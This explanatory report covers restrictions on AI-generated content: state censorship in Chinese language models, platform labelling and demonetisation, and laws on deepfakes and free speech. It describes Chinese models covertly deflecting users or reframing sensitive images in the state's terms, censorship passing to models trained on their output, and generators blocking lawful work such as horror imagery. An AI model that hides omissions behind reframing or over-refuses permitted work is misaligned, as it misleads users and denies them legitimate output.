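
### Chinese models under state control

The Chinese government controls the political output of AI systems directly. AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before public launch, and 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the restrictions to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and to 2020 rules on online content, which require filtering and penalise companies that don't comply. A Chinese developer therefore risks much more by letting criticism of Xi Jinping through than by annoying a user with a wrongful block.

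In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in February 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and events that the government had censored on social media.

CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. The Chinese range excludes ChatGLM, whose rate was about 10%, according to JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*. So Chinese developers seem to have some freedom over how strictly to apply the same national rules.

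When the Chinese models did answer, their responses were shorter and less accurate, but the differences shrank for less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that technology and the market can't fully explain the gap, because models that were simply worse should have done about as badly on the less sensitive questions too. However, Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and several of the models are now old. In the more recent test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, only DeepSeek and Qwen refused to summarise other people's arguments, and every such refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen or the treatment of the Uyghurs.

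DeepSeek's favourable opinions of governments in the Oversight Board's test also seem specific to China. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer about China's authorities all 60 times. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its answers, compared with 2% for Turkey.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research which found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models trained on its output. A company outside China could build a writing tool on such a model and unknowingly adopt its restrictions.

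Less visible methods may also be replacing open refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models resist political criticism as well as requests connected with collective action. When the prompt is in Chinese, they often deflect it, for example by directing the user to official channels. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar shift in models that interpret pictures, although it did not test models that draw them. Over 21,708 trials with nine models, newer generations refused less but more often described politically sensitive images in the state's terms. Such reframing is harder to notice than a refusal, which shows users that something is missing and lets them try another model.

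## How content platforms treat AI-made work

A platform that publishes an AI-made work can label it, recommend it less, stop paying for it, remove it or ban the account that posted it. A drop in recommendations is harder to detect than a chatbot's refusal, because a filmmaker whose video reaches few viewers may never learn whether the platform ranked it lower or people just didn't like it.

A content platform doesn't see the prompt, the rejected drafts or the photograph the user started from. If somebody posts a fake nude of a real woman, the file may not show that it is fake. But the platform has information that the generator lacked, such as the title, the description, the account's other uploads and viewers' reactions. The woman can report the picture herself if she finds out about it. Seeing the finished work also helps the platform treat a horror director fairly, because severed limbs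 are easier to judge in a film than in a one-line request.

However, the platform usually acts late, when people may already have saved copies. It also has many uploads to check. YouTube alone receives more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026).

### What the rules of 40 platforms cover

After studying the rules of 14 generators, Lan Gao's team at the University of Chicago examined the sites where people post AI-made work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 popular social media platforms, half from an earlier study of content rules and half from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025, the team's software collected 2,518 pages that mentioned AI, including terms of service, help pages and company blogs. Two researchers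 checked every page, kept 431 relevant passages and sorted them by theme.

They found explicit rules about AI-made work on 27 of the 40 platforms:

| Kind of measure | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Applying existing bans, such as those on scams and abuse, to AI-made work | 25 |
| Asking users to disclose AI use, or adding labels automatically | 18 |
| Helping users to recognise, label or avoid AI-made work | 17 |
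| Controlling what the platform's own AI tools make and how users share it | 14 |
| Limiting the money people can earn from AI-made work | 6 |
| Restricting AI-made work that breaks no other rule | 5 |

Few platforms treated a work as worse just because AI had made it. The exceptions were mostly sites for art, writing or expertise. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned AI answers partly because anyone who wanted one could ask a chatbot. Yelp banned reviews written with AI.

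Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content, and their definitions differed. TikTok included anything that AI had generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv included only works in which AI did all or most of the production. An illustration in which only the background was made with AI would therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

These counts cover only what platforms published, not what they did, and they go out of date quickly. For example, YouTube isn't among the six platforms counted as limiting earnings, but it now has probably the best-known rule of that kind.

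### How a work gets an AI label

The simplest method is to ask the maker. Fourteen of the platforms had disclosure rules, and some of them, including YouTube, required disclosure only for realistic material, so an obvious cartoon needed no label. Asking works for honest people, but a swindler who has faked a video of a bank queue won't disclose it. Only five platforms described penalties for people who repeatedly failed to disclose.

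Nine platforms looked for marks the generator had put in the file, such as a watermark or a C2PA record. Bad actors can get around these marks, and many open-weight models don't add them. Gao and colleagues also cite research that found platforms often fail to label files even when the marks are present.

Labels can also wrongly suggest that AI made a real image. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs that they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is less likely to be false because it is vaguer, but is also less useful to a viewer who wants to know whether the event happened.

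Five platforms also used detection software, which looks for statistical traces of AI in the work itself. Gao and colleagues call such classifiers "often unreliable", citing bias and low accuracy, but don't give error rates. Platforms disclose little about how often their own detectors are wrong, so outsiders can't tell how much human work they mislabel.

The base rate matters here, as it does for a generator's filters. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If half of all uploads are AI-made, about 1% of its flags will be wrong. If only one upload in a hundred is AI-made, about half of its flags will be wrong:

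(0.99 × 1%) / (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 95%) ≈ 51%.

A detector that works well on a music service with many AI songs could do harm on a site where nearly everyone uploads their own work, because a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

Asking a person to check the result may not help much. In an Ipsos survey for Deezer, a French music-streaming service, 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Only 3% passed, which suggests that listeners usually took the AI songs for human ones.

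A musician can't easily prove that she wrote a song herself. She may have early recordings or project files, but they help only if somebody will look at them. Of the 13 platforms in the Chicago study that applied labels automatically, only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their work was mislabelled.

### Deezer hides AI music from recommendations

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of its new music, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. They still appear in search results, but Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that lets subscribers remove them.

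Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Usually, a fraudster uploads many songs and has software play them to collect royalties. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from its royalty calculations. If 85% is roughly right for this year too, non-fraudulent streams of fully AI-generated music make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

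This is fairly strong evidence against the fear of an uncontrollable flood, at least if the fear is that AI songs will crowd out everything else people listen to. Nobody has stopped the uploads, but a song that nobody hears does little harm beyond the cost of storing it. By this measure, Deezer has the problem under control, although it has no control over the music generators.

Deezer can count only the AI music that it detects. The low share is also partly due to Deezer's decision to stop recommending that music, so it doesn't show that people would avoid AI songs if Deezer recommended them.

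Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) gives a figure that seems to point the other way. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* reports an earlier figure of 43%. But a single track is a low bar. If each song in a library had a 0.3% chance of being AI-made, independently of the rest, the chance of finding at least one among 280 songs would be

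1 − 0.997²⁸⁰ ≈ 57%.

AI music can be in most people's libraries and still be a tiny part of what they play. Most of them probably don't know this, since 74% of the streaming users in the Ipsos survey thought their playlists had no AI music.

In late 2025 the video-software company Kapwing found that more than 20% of the videos YouTube showed to new viewers were low-quality AI videos made mainly to collect views, or "slop". Among 15,000 leading channels, it found 278 that posted only AI-made videos, with more than 63 billion views between them (Dömös, 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). New viewers aren't typical, because YouTube doesn't yet know what they like, and Kapwing's definition of slop is partly a matter of taste. Even so, the contrast with Deezer suggests that a platform's recommendations matter more than the number of uploads.

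Ranking AI-made songs lower can also harm human musicians. With a hypothetical 1% error rate, Deezer's detector could wrongly hide up to about 900 human songs a day. An established singer would notice and complain, but a beginner with 40 listeners might assume her song was bad.

In July, Deezer announced plans to delete tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*. If the rule on unplayed tracks also covers human songs, it will mostly affect obscure musicians who have done nothing wrong. In October, Deezer still described removal as a possible step that needed careful thought.

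### YouTube withholds payment

YouTube allows AI-generated videos but doesn't pay for all of them, as McClure (2026) explained in August in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. Creators normally earn advertising money through the YouTube Partner Program, which is open to channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. In July YouTube described three kinds of content that can cost a channel its place:

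- **Generic or repetitive videos**, including AI videos made from templates without the creator's own insights or perspective.
- **Off-putting videos**, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress, or a realistic fake of a celebrity's death.
- **AI personas on sensitive topics**, such as an invented doctor who recommends remedies or an invented lawyer who gives legal advice.

Only the rule on personas depends on whether a channel uses AI. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that channels with too much off-putting content can lose their income whether or not they use AI, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (2026). The videos can stay online if they break no other rule.

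The horror director should still be able to earn money from his battle scene if it belongs to a story. But YouTube's examples of videos it won't pay for include those that repeatedly use violence without a cohesive narrative and those that stitch together unrelated AI clips to shock people. A reel of his bloodiest shots might earn nothing, and many respectable experimental films would struggle with the same test. YouTube is judging quality here, and people disagree about that much more than about whether a fake nude is harmful.

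The penalty can also be much larger than the offence. The policy applies to a whole channel, and YouTube says its reviewers can't check every video. They may focus on the channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time. Someone who has made 100 careful documentaries and one popular series from a template could lose the income from all their videos.

Some creators say that YouTube's campaign against slop has hurt people who don't use AI. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaints of "faceless" creators, who narrate videos without appearing on camera, a format much older than AI video. They say that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who show their faces.

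This is plausible, since slop channels rarely have a real host, but it is hard to confirm from outside. Viewers may have independently become suspicious of disembodied voices, or the slop may have taken some of the audience. A creator whose views have fallen can't tell which cause is responsible, and she can't appeal a decision that nobody has told her about.

YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Viewers can judge how a video was made less reliably than whether they enjoyed it. In August, fans of the science educator Hank Green suspected him of reading an AI-written script because he used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback", which is common in chatbots' answers. Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that Green denied reading from a script but admitted using AI for research. A five-point scale can't record that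 the fans were wrong about the script but right that AI had been involved.

YouTube's main reply is that it hasn't changed the rules. When it renamed its policy on repetitive content in July 2025, a spokeswoman called this a "minor update", according to Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering*. Halprin said in 2026 that there was "no change in our underlying policy at all". YouTube has also reassured creators that they can use AI to improve their videos and still earn money. These answers would satisfy creators who feared a new rule, but not those who fear stricter enforcement of an old one, since they can lose their income without any change to the policy.

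Withholding payment deters only people who want to be paid by YouTube, not someone who posts a fake nude out of spite or a government that wants its propaganda seen. It doesn't fully protect advertisers either. As The Current points out, YouTube has allowed ads on all videos since 2021, including those from channels outside the Partner Program. A company's ad may therefore still appear beside a slop video whose maker is paid nothing.

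In December 2026 YouTube extended the approach to music. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced that YouTube was starting to exclude "fully AI" tracks from music subscription payouts. YouTube will also label songs in which AI plays a significant part, according to MobileSyrup's *YouTube will exclude AI-generated music from subscription payouts* (2026). As Hutchinson (2026) notes in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, the change raises the question of which tracks count as "fully AI". A singer who records her own voice over a generated backing track presumably still gets paid. It's less clear whether a songwriter who writes the words and melody and has a generator perform them will be paid.

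For now human musicians probably gain little money from such a rule. If a service divides its subscription income according to streams, and AI tracks have 2% of them, excluding those tracks raises everyone else's income by

1 / 0.98 − 1 ≈ 2%.

AI music may make up a larger share of listening on YouTube than on Deezer, and that share could grow. A study for CISAC, which represents authors' societies internationally, estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. CISAC's members have an obvious interest in the subject, and Deezer's current figures are far from that estimate.

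### Removal and bans

The music service Tidal chose a much blunter rule in late November 2026, when it introduced what Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, calls a "hardline ban" on AI music. A ban is easy to explain, but it makes detection errors more harmful. Fans can still find a human song that Deezer mislabels, but not one that a service has removed.

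Platforms can reduce these mistakes by removing works in response to complaints from the people affected. YouTube's likeness detection looks for videos in which AI seems to have generated or altered a creator's face, and the creator can then request removal through YouTube's privacy complaint process. Diab also announced a similar tool for singing voices, which lets the artist request removal or leave the imitation up. This partly solves the problem of consent, since the software only has to find a match and the person decides whether to object.

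YouTube's system can fail both the people depicted and the people who make the work. The face tool is open only to adults who own or manage a channel and isn't available in every country, so the woman on the train may not be eligible. A famous singer, on the other hand, might ask YouTube to remove a parody of her that the law allows. YouTube, which earns more from the singer, would then have to choose between her request and the parodist's freedom.

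Constantin reports that YouTube also terminated 16 entire channels in January 2026, with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. In another case, it terminated a network of political personas whose commenters overlapped substantially with the audiences of right-leaning channels. The Next Web notes that YouTube relied on its rule against spam and deceptive practices, not on any finding that the videos were inaccurate.

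With a spam rule, YouTube doesn't have to decide which political claims are true, and it can apply the rule equally to the left and the right. But the rule can miss people who publish falsehoods slowly and under their own names, and it can catch honest creators who post a lot of similar videos.

People who lose a work or income this way often have little recourse. The Chicago researchers found no platform that described a way to appeal its limits on earnings from AI-made work. Medium, a site for essays and articles, told writers that removal from its payment programme for putting AI-generated work behind its paywall was final. This is hard to defend when detecting AI text is so unreliable.

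### Pressure from app stores and payment companies

Platforms also depend on other companies. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, and payment companies have similar power over any site that charges its users. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai told users that it was losing its card processor. It said some payment companies considered generators that allow adult material high-risk, even when the material was legal. Civitai stayed open and looked for other ways to take payments.

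A card processor knows even less about the work than a platform does. It assesses the business and its category of risk without looking at the pictures, so it can't distinguish an invented nude from a fake nude of a real woman. Like a developer, it has more to fear from a scandal than from losing one small customer, but its caution affects everyone on the site at once.

This bluntness matters less when nearly everything on a site is harmful. Probably little legitimate art disappeared when MrDeepFakes lost its supplier, but Civitai also hosted a great deal of ordinary work. A payment company worried about fake nudes could have made a ban on models of real people a condition of service, without restricting invented figures. Civitai adopted such a ban that spring.

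## What laws require and what limits them

A payment company worried about fake nudes can drop a website on suspicion alone, but a government usually has to pass a law first, and in many countries that law has to survive a challenge in court. Laws can apply when someone makes a work, when a company offers the tool, when a work appears without a label, or after the work is published. Laws that apply earlier can prevent more harm, but they also affect more people who have done nothing wrong.

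### Making a work

Many laws on fake nudes apply only once somebody shares the picture. England and Wales went further in February 2026, when an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. It is now a crime to intentionally create or request a fake intimate image of an adult who hasn't consented, unless the person doing so reasonably believes that the adult consents. A request is an offence even if no picture results. A reasonable excuse is a defence. A magistrates' court can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both.

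This law would apply to the man on the train as soon as he sent his prompt. It wouldn't apply to the horror director, because the severed limbs don't belong to a real person and the images aren't intimate. Finding the offender is difficult. Grok's users made their requests in public replies, but a man who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with a developer. The woman may never learn that the picture exists.

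### Offering a tool

The European Union bans companies from offering AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The ban covers ordinary nudification apps because their purpose is to make such material. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

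The ban covers only material that shows exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It therefore doesn't cover a picture that shows the woman from the train in an ordinary bikini, although Grok's bikini pictures caused much of the outcry earlier in the year.

Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection, and a way to report misuse. Developers must also expect users to try to get around these measures, and must correct the failures they learn about.

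The regulation sets no maximum miss rate, so a developer has to guess how low is low enough. OpenAI's filters for Sora 2 missed 1.6% of sexual videos with a real person's likeness. If a user got the model to produce 50 such videos, and the filters' errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.984⁵⁰ ≈ 55%.

A regulator could call that a reproducible outcome. The developer could reply that its filters were as good as anyone's.

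The regulation takes a developer's release strategy into account when judging which corrections are reasonable, since nobody can add a filter to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Oxford Internet Institute found that users could teach a model one person's face with 20 pictures and 15 minutes of computing. The original developer may escape responsibility for the result if this counts as a "significant technical modification"; otherwise, releasing an open-weight image model in Europe becomes quite risky.

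The drafters tried to protect legitimate work. The ban excludes cartoonish pictures, nudes of invented people, medical images, and edits such as changing the background of an existing nude. The artist's bare-breasted sphinx would therefore be legal. A company may even offer a tool for making nudes of real people if it reliably collects and records their consent.

On this basis the European Union describes the ban as a justified and "closely tailored" interference with free expression. That seems a fair description of the legal definition. Filters may still block much more than the ban covers, because developers can be fined for failing to block banned content but not for blocking lawful content such as the sphinx.

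The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For large companies the higher figure applies, and for small and medium-sized ones the lower, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. A small nudification business with €2 million in sales therefore risks at most

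7% × €2,000,000 = €140,000.

Some owners might treat that as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the EU market would probably hurt them more.

The ban also covers "deployers" who use a system to make such material. However, the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The man on the train probably isn't a deployer, so any prosecution would have to be under his own country's criminal law.

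Critics worry mainly about enforcement. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to enforce it actively instead of waiting for complaints, according to the Green party's press release, Grüne (2026). Austria still had not named an authority to supervise the ban, although the deadline was August 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) lists Belgium and Croatia as the other countries without a proper framework.

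A new prohibition adds little if officials don't enforce the existing ones, and the Digital Services Act case against X over Grok was still open when the ban began. But the ban lets people go directly to court instead of waiting for a slow regulator. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. The Commission can find these companies much more easily than the owner of an anonymous website.

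The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Developers have to obey the ban even before the guidelines are final.

### Labelling AI-made work

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has also required labels. Under Article 50, developers must mark generated text, pictures, audio and video in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. Deployers must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Generators on the EU market before August had until December 2 to add the marks.

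The maker of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose any deepfake in it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, perhaps in the credits if it's a film.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025, and they go further:

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Developers must add a machine-readable mark | Developers must add file data that include their name or code and a number for the work |
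| Visible label | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some texts on public affairs | Developers must label output that could mislead people, and users must declare AI-made work when they post it |
| Platforms | Article 50 gives them no duty to check uploads | They must check for hidden marks and label works as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected |
| Private users | Mostly exempt | Covered |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Authorities use existing laws, since the measures set no fine of their own |

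China's system closes some obvious gaps. Someone who posts a fake AI video of a bank queue, whether for amusement or profit, has to declare that it was made with AI, and the platform has to look for signs of AI if they don't. The measures also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging a label.

Sites will inevitably put the "suspected" label on some human work, especially where few uploads are AI-made, because many of a detector's flags will then be wrong.

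A more serious concern is that, in a country that punishes criticism of its leaders, the police could use a developer's records to find the maker of a satirical picture. A Chinese developer may give a user a work without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the developer must then keep a log with information about the user for at least six months. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a mark showing that AI made the work, but doesn't require the mark to identify the user.

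The EU relies partly on a voluntary code of practice to work out the technical details. Under the July amendments, the Commission can impose common rules if it judges the code inadequate.

### Removing a published work

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the main US federal law on fake nudes, applies once somebody publishes a picture. Since May 19, 2025, it has been a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent if the publisher intends harm or causes it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for certain pictures of minors. A reasonable person must be unable to tell the forgery from a real picture, so the offence doesn't cover an obvious cartoon, however humiliating.

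A second part of the Act gives platforms a duty to remove intimate pictures. If the woman on the train finds one of herself, she or her representative must send the platform:

1. a signature, which can be electronic
2. enough information to find the picture
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, with any relevant details
4. her contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. If somebody crops the picture and posts it again, the new copy isn't identical, so the person who wanted it removed may have to request removal again. The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from users, as the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) explains.

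Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up this process, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the requirement that day. According to the FTC (2026), its chairman had already written to the major platforms, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. On May 20, the FTC announced warning letters to 12 companies that had nudification tools and appeared to have no removal process. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

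The second set of letters shows how limited this part of the Act is. A nudification service can comply by adding a removal form and answering requests on time, while its tool continues to make fake nude images of people. Minnesota and the EU have tried to ban such tools instead.

The FTC doesn't appear to have sued a platform over the 48-hour rule. As of September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed people to a complaint site if a platform had missed the deadline.

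Prosecutors have been more active. The Justice Department seized several websites that had published forged nudes of women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in the first sentencing in a case under the Act. That is far above the Act's maximum for a single offence. His crimes involved real and AI-made sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his case is a poor guide to the sentence for publishing one fake.

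Free-speech lawyers object mainly to the removal process. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up a picture it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith.

Suppose that wrongly removing a picture costs a platform $5 in annoyed users, and that the FTC punishes one failure in a hundred. A platform that cares only about money should then remove a reported picture whenever the chance that the report is right exceeds

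$5 / (1% × $53,088) ≈ 0.9%.

The figures are invented, but the platform's incentive is clear. The 48-hour limit makes this worse, because a small site may have nobody who can look into a dispute over a weekend. A false report could lead a site to remove a photographer's lawful nude or a news picture that embarrasses a politician. The political worry is hard for the Act's supporters to dismiss, since President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself too.

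Wrongful removals should do less damage than in a system that covered every kind of complaint, because reports must concern intimate pictures, and removing most of those probably does little harm to public debate. For the woman, 48 hours is already a long time. Counting wrongful removals would help settle the argument, but the Act doesn't require platforms to publish a count.

US copyright law lets the person who posted a work dispute its removal, and the platform then restores it within about two weeks unless the complainant sues. The Take It Down Act has no such procedure. Adding the same one would be a mistake, because a woman who had a fake picture of herself removed would have to go to court within days or see it return. A quick appeal to an independent reviewer, with the picture offline in the meantime, would be kinder to her and still give a photographer a chance to contest a removal.

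### California's laws against election deepfakes

The First Amendment limits what American governments can ban. The clearest example so far of how it applies to AI-made work involves Christopher Kohls, who publishes political comedy online. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make fun of her. After Elon Musk shared it, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal.

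Newsom signed two laws that September. AB 2839 banned people from maliciously distributing materially deceptive pictures, audio or video about candidates and elections in the months around a vote. It allowed satire with a label, but the label's text had to be at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls argued that a label of that size would fill his screen. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content.

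In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of California's AB 2839. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez thought people could answer a misleading video with more speech, and laws against fraud and defamation were still available. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down permanently.

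Mendez also struck down AB 2655 that month, but for a different reason. California couldn't override Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. He therefore didn't have to decide whether requiring platforms to remove deepfakes would violate the First Amendment.

Kohls received the same protection a cartoonist would have, even though AI had generated the voice. That protection doesn't cover every political fake, but AB 2839 treated jokes and frauds too much alike. A realistic recording that tells voters the wrong election date is much easier to ban than a joke about a candidate, because it does a specific harm that a reply would come too late to prevent.

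Minnesota's law against nudification tools may provide the next test. xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun both nudification apps and Grok, but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. An overbroad law could fail the woman on the train, because if a court strikes it down, it won't protect her and xAI can present itself as a defender of free speech.

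### Whether a generator's output is speech

Kohls wrote the joke himself and used AI as a tool. Courts have found it harder to classify chatbot output, which no person wrote. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and therefore barred her claims.

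In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and she allowed claims that treated the app's design as a defective product. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She left open whether the output was speech, though people on both sides have since quoted her as if she had decided it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule.

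The same week, a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a chatbot's output without deciding whether a chatbot has speech rights of its own. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that he was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact.

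The argument for protection is that developers choose how a model answers, much as an editor chooses what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own rules. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that protection might be weaker when an AI system makes the choices and no person has decided what to express. That may apply to the claim that Walters was an embezzler, which OpenAI never decided to make.

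Protecting users may be a better approach, since it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model can express itself. If a state banned generators from drawing battlefields with severed limbs, the horror director could argue that the ban interfered with his film and his audience's right to see it. A rule that forbids chatbots from encouraging a child to kill himself interferes with far less that people value. The director's argument would not help him against a private developer.

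### Federal action against biased models

A government can also influence output without banning any particular work. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Their developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

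The order gives a real example of the problem, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Someone illustrating a history book would have good reason to complain about that, whatever their politics.

Supporters of the order can argue that the government is only a customer, so it may choose a neutral model just as it may choose a fast one, and developers can still sell whatever they like to everyone else. Developers can also comply partly by disclosing the instructions and specifications that shape a model's answers, which would be useful to the public too.

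But the order also singles out one side's ideas, describing diversity, equity and inclusion as among the most destructive ideologies in this area. Developers usually build one main model for all their customers, so if a company retrains it to keep a valuable government contract, a novelist who has never worked for the government will also get the changed answers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views they dislike. A purchasing rule isn't obviously coercion, but it gets closer to coercion as the contracts grow.

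The FTC's 2026 proposal on "ideologically motivated distortions" has a wider reach, because consumer-protection law covers models sold to the public. If a company advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly slants its answers, punishing it is ordinary enforcement against false advertising. It is much more worrying if the FTC decides for itself which answer to a disputed political question is undistorted. An administration of the other party could use the same power to reach the opposite conclusion.

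### How six jurisdictions compare

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked six jurisdictions in October 2025 by how well their laws and public policies protect free speech in generative AI. Their benchmark was international human rights law, under which a restriction should be clear, necessary and proportionate. They and the contributors who wrote the country chapters examined general free-speech standards, AI-specific laws, defamation, explicit content, hate speech, political content and copyright. They also considered measures that promote expression, such as teaching people about AI.

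| Rank | Jurisdiction | Score | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 93.8% | A patchwork of state laws, for example on political deepfakes |
| 2 | European Union | 91.3% | Broad hate-speech rules and poorly defined "systemic risk" |
| 3 | Brazil | 85.8% | A shift towards intervention, and vague terms in a proposed AI law |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.0% | Strict defamation law |
| 5 | India | 58.5% | Excessive removal of lawful speech and selective enforcement |
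| 6 | China | 12.0% | State control of AI output, including a duty to reflect "socialist core values" |

China's last place would be hard to dispute under any reasonable criteria. At the top, only 2.5 points separate the United States from the European Union, so a slightly different weighting of the topics could reverse their order.

A critic could also object that ranking countries by how well they protect speech doesn't show which ones have good laws. Human rights law protects privacy as well as expression, and the woman on the train would want to know whether she can get a fake nude removed and its maker punished. A country could score well on a speech index while giving her few remedies, depending on how the index treats laws against such images.

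Some of the difference between countries' scores may also come from differences between authors, since two careful lawyers can disagree about whether a hate-speech law is proportionate. Staff of The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, wrote the chapters on the United States and the European Union, while outside experts each wrote about one of the other four countries.

The ranking is also a year old. Since October 2025, the 48-hour rule has begun to apply to American platforms, the FTC has proposed its policy on distorted answers, and the European Union has begun to enforce its labelling duties and its nudification ban.

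## When a developer's restriction counts as censorship

Most countries' laws allow a horror director to show severed limbs, so when an image generator refuses to draw them, the restriction is usually the developer's own choice. Some writers call this censorship. Others reserve the word for restrictions by governments, because a government can imprison the director, while a developer can only decline to help.

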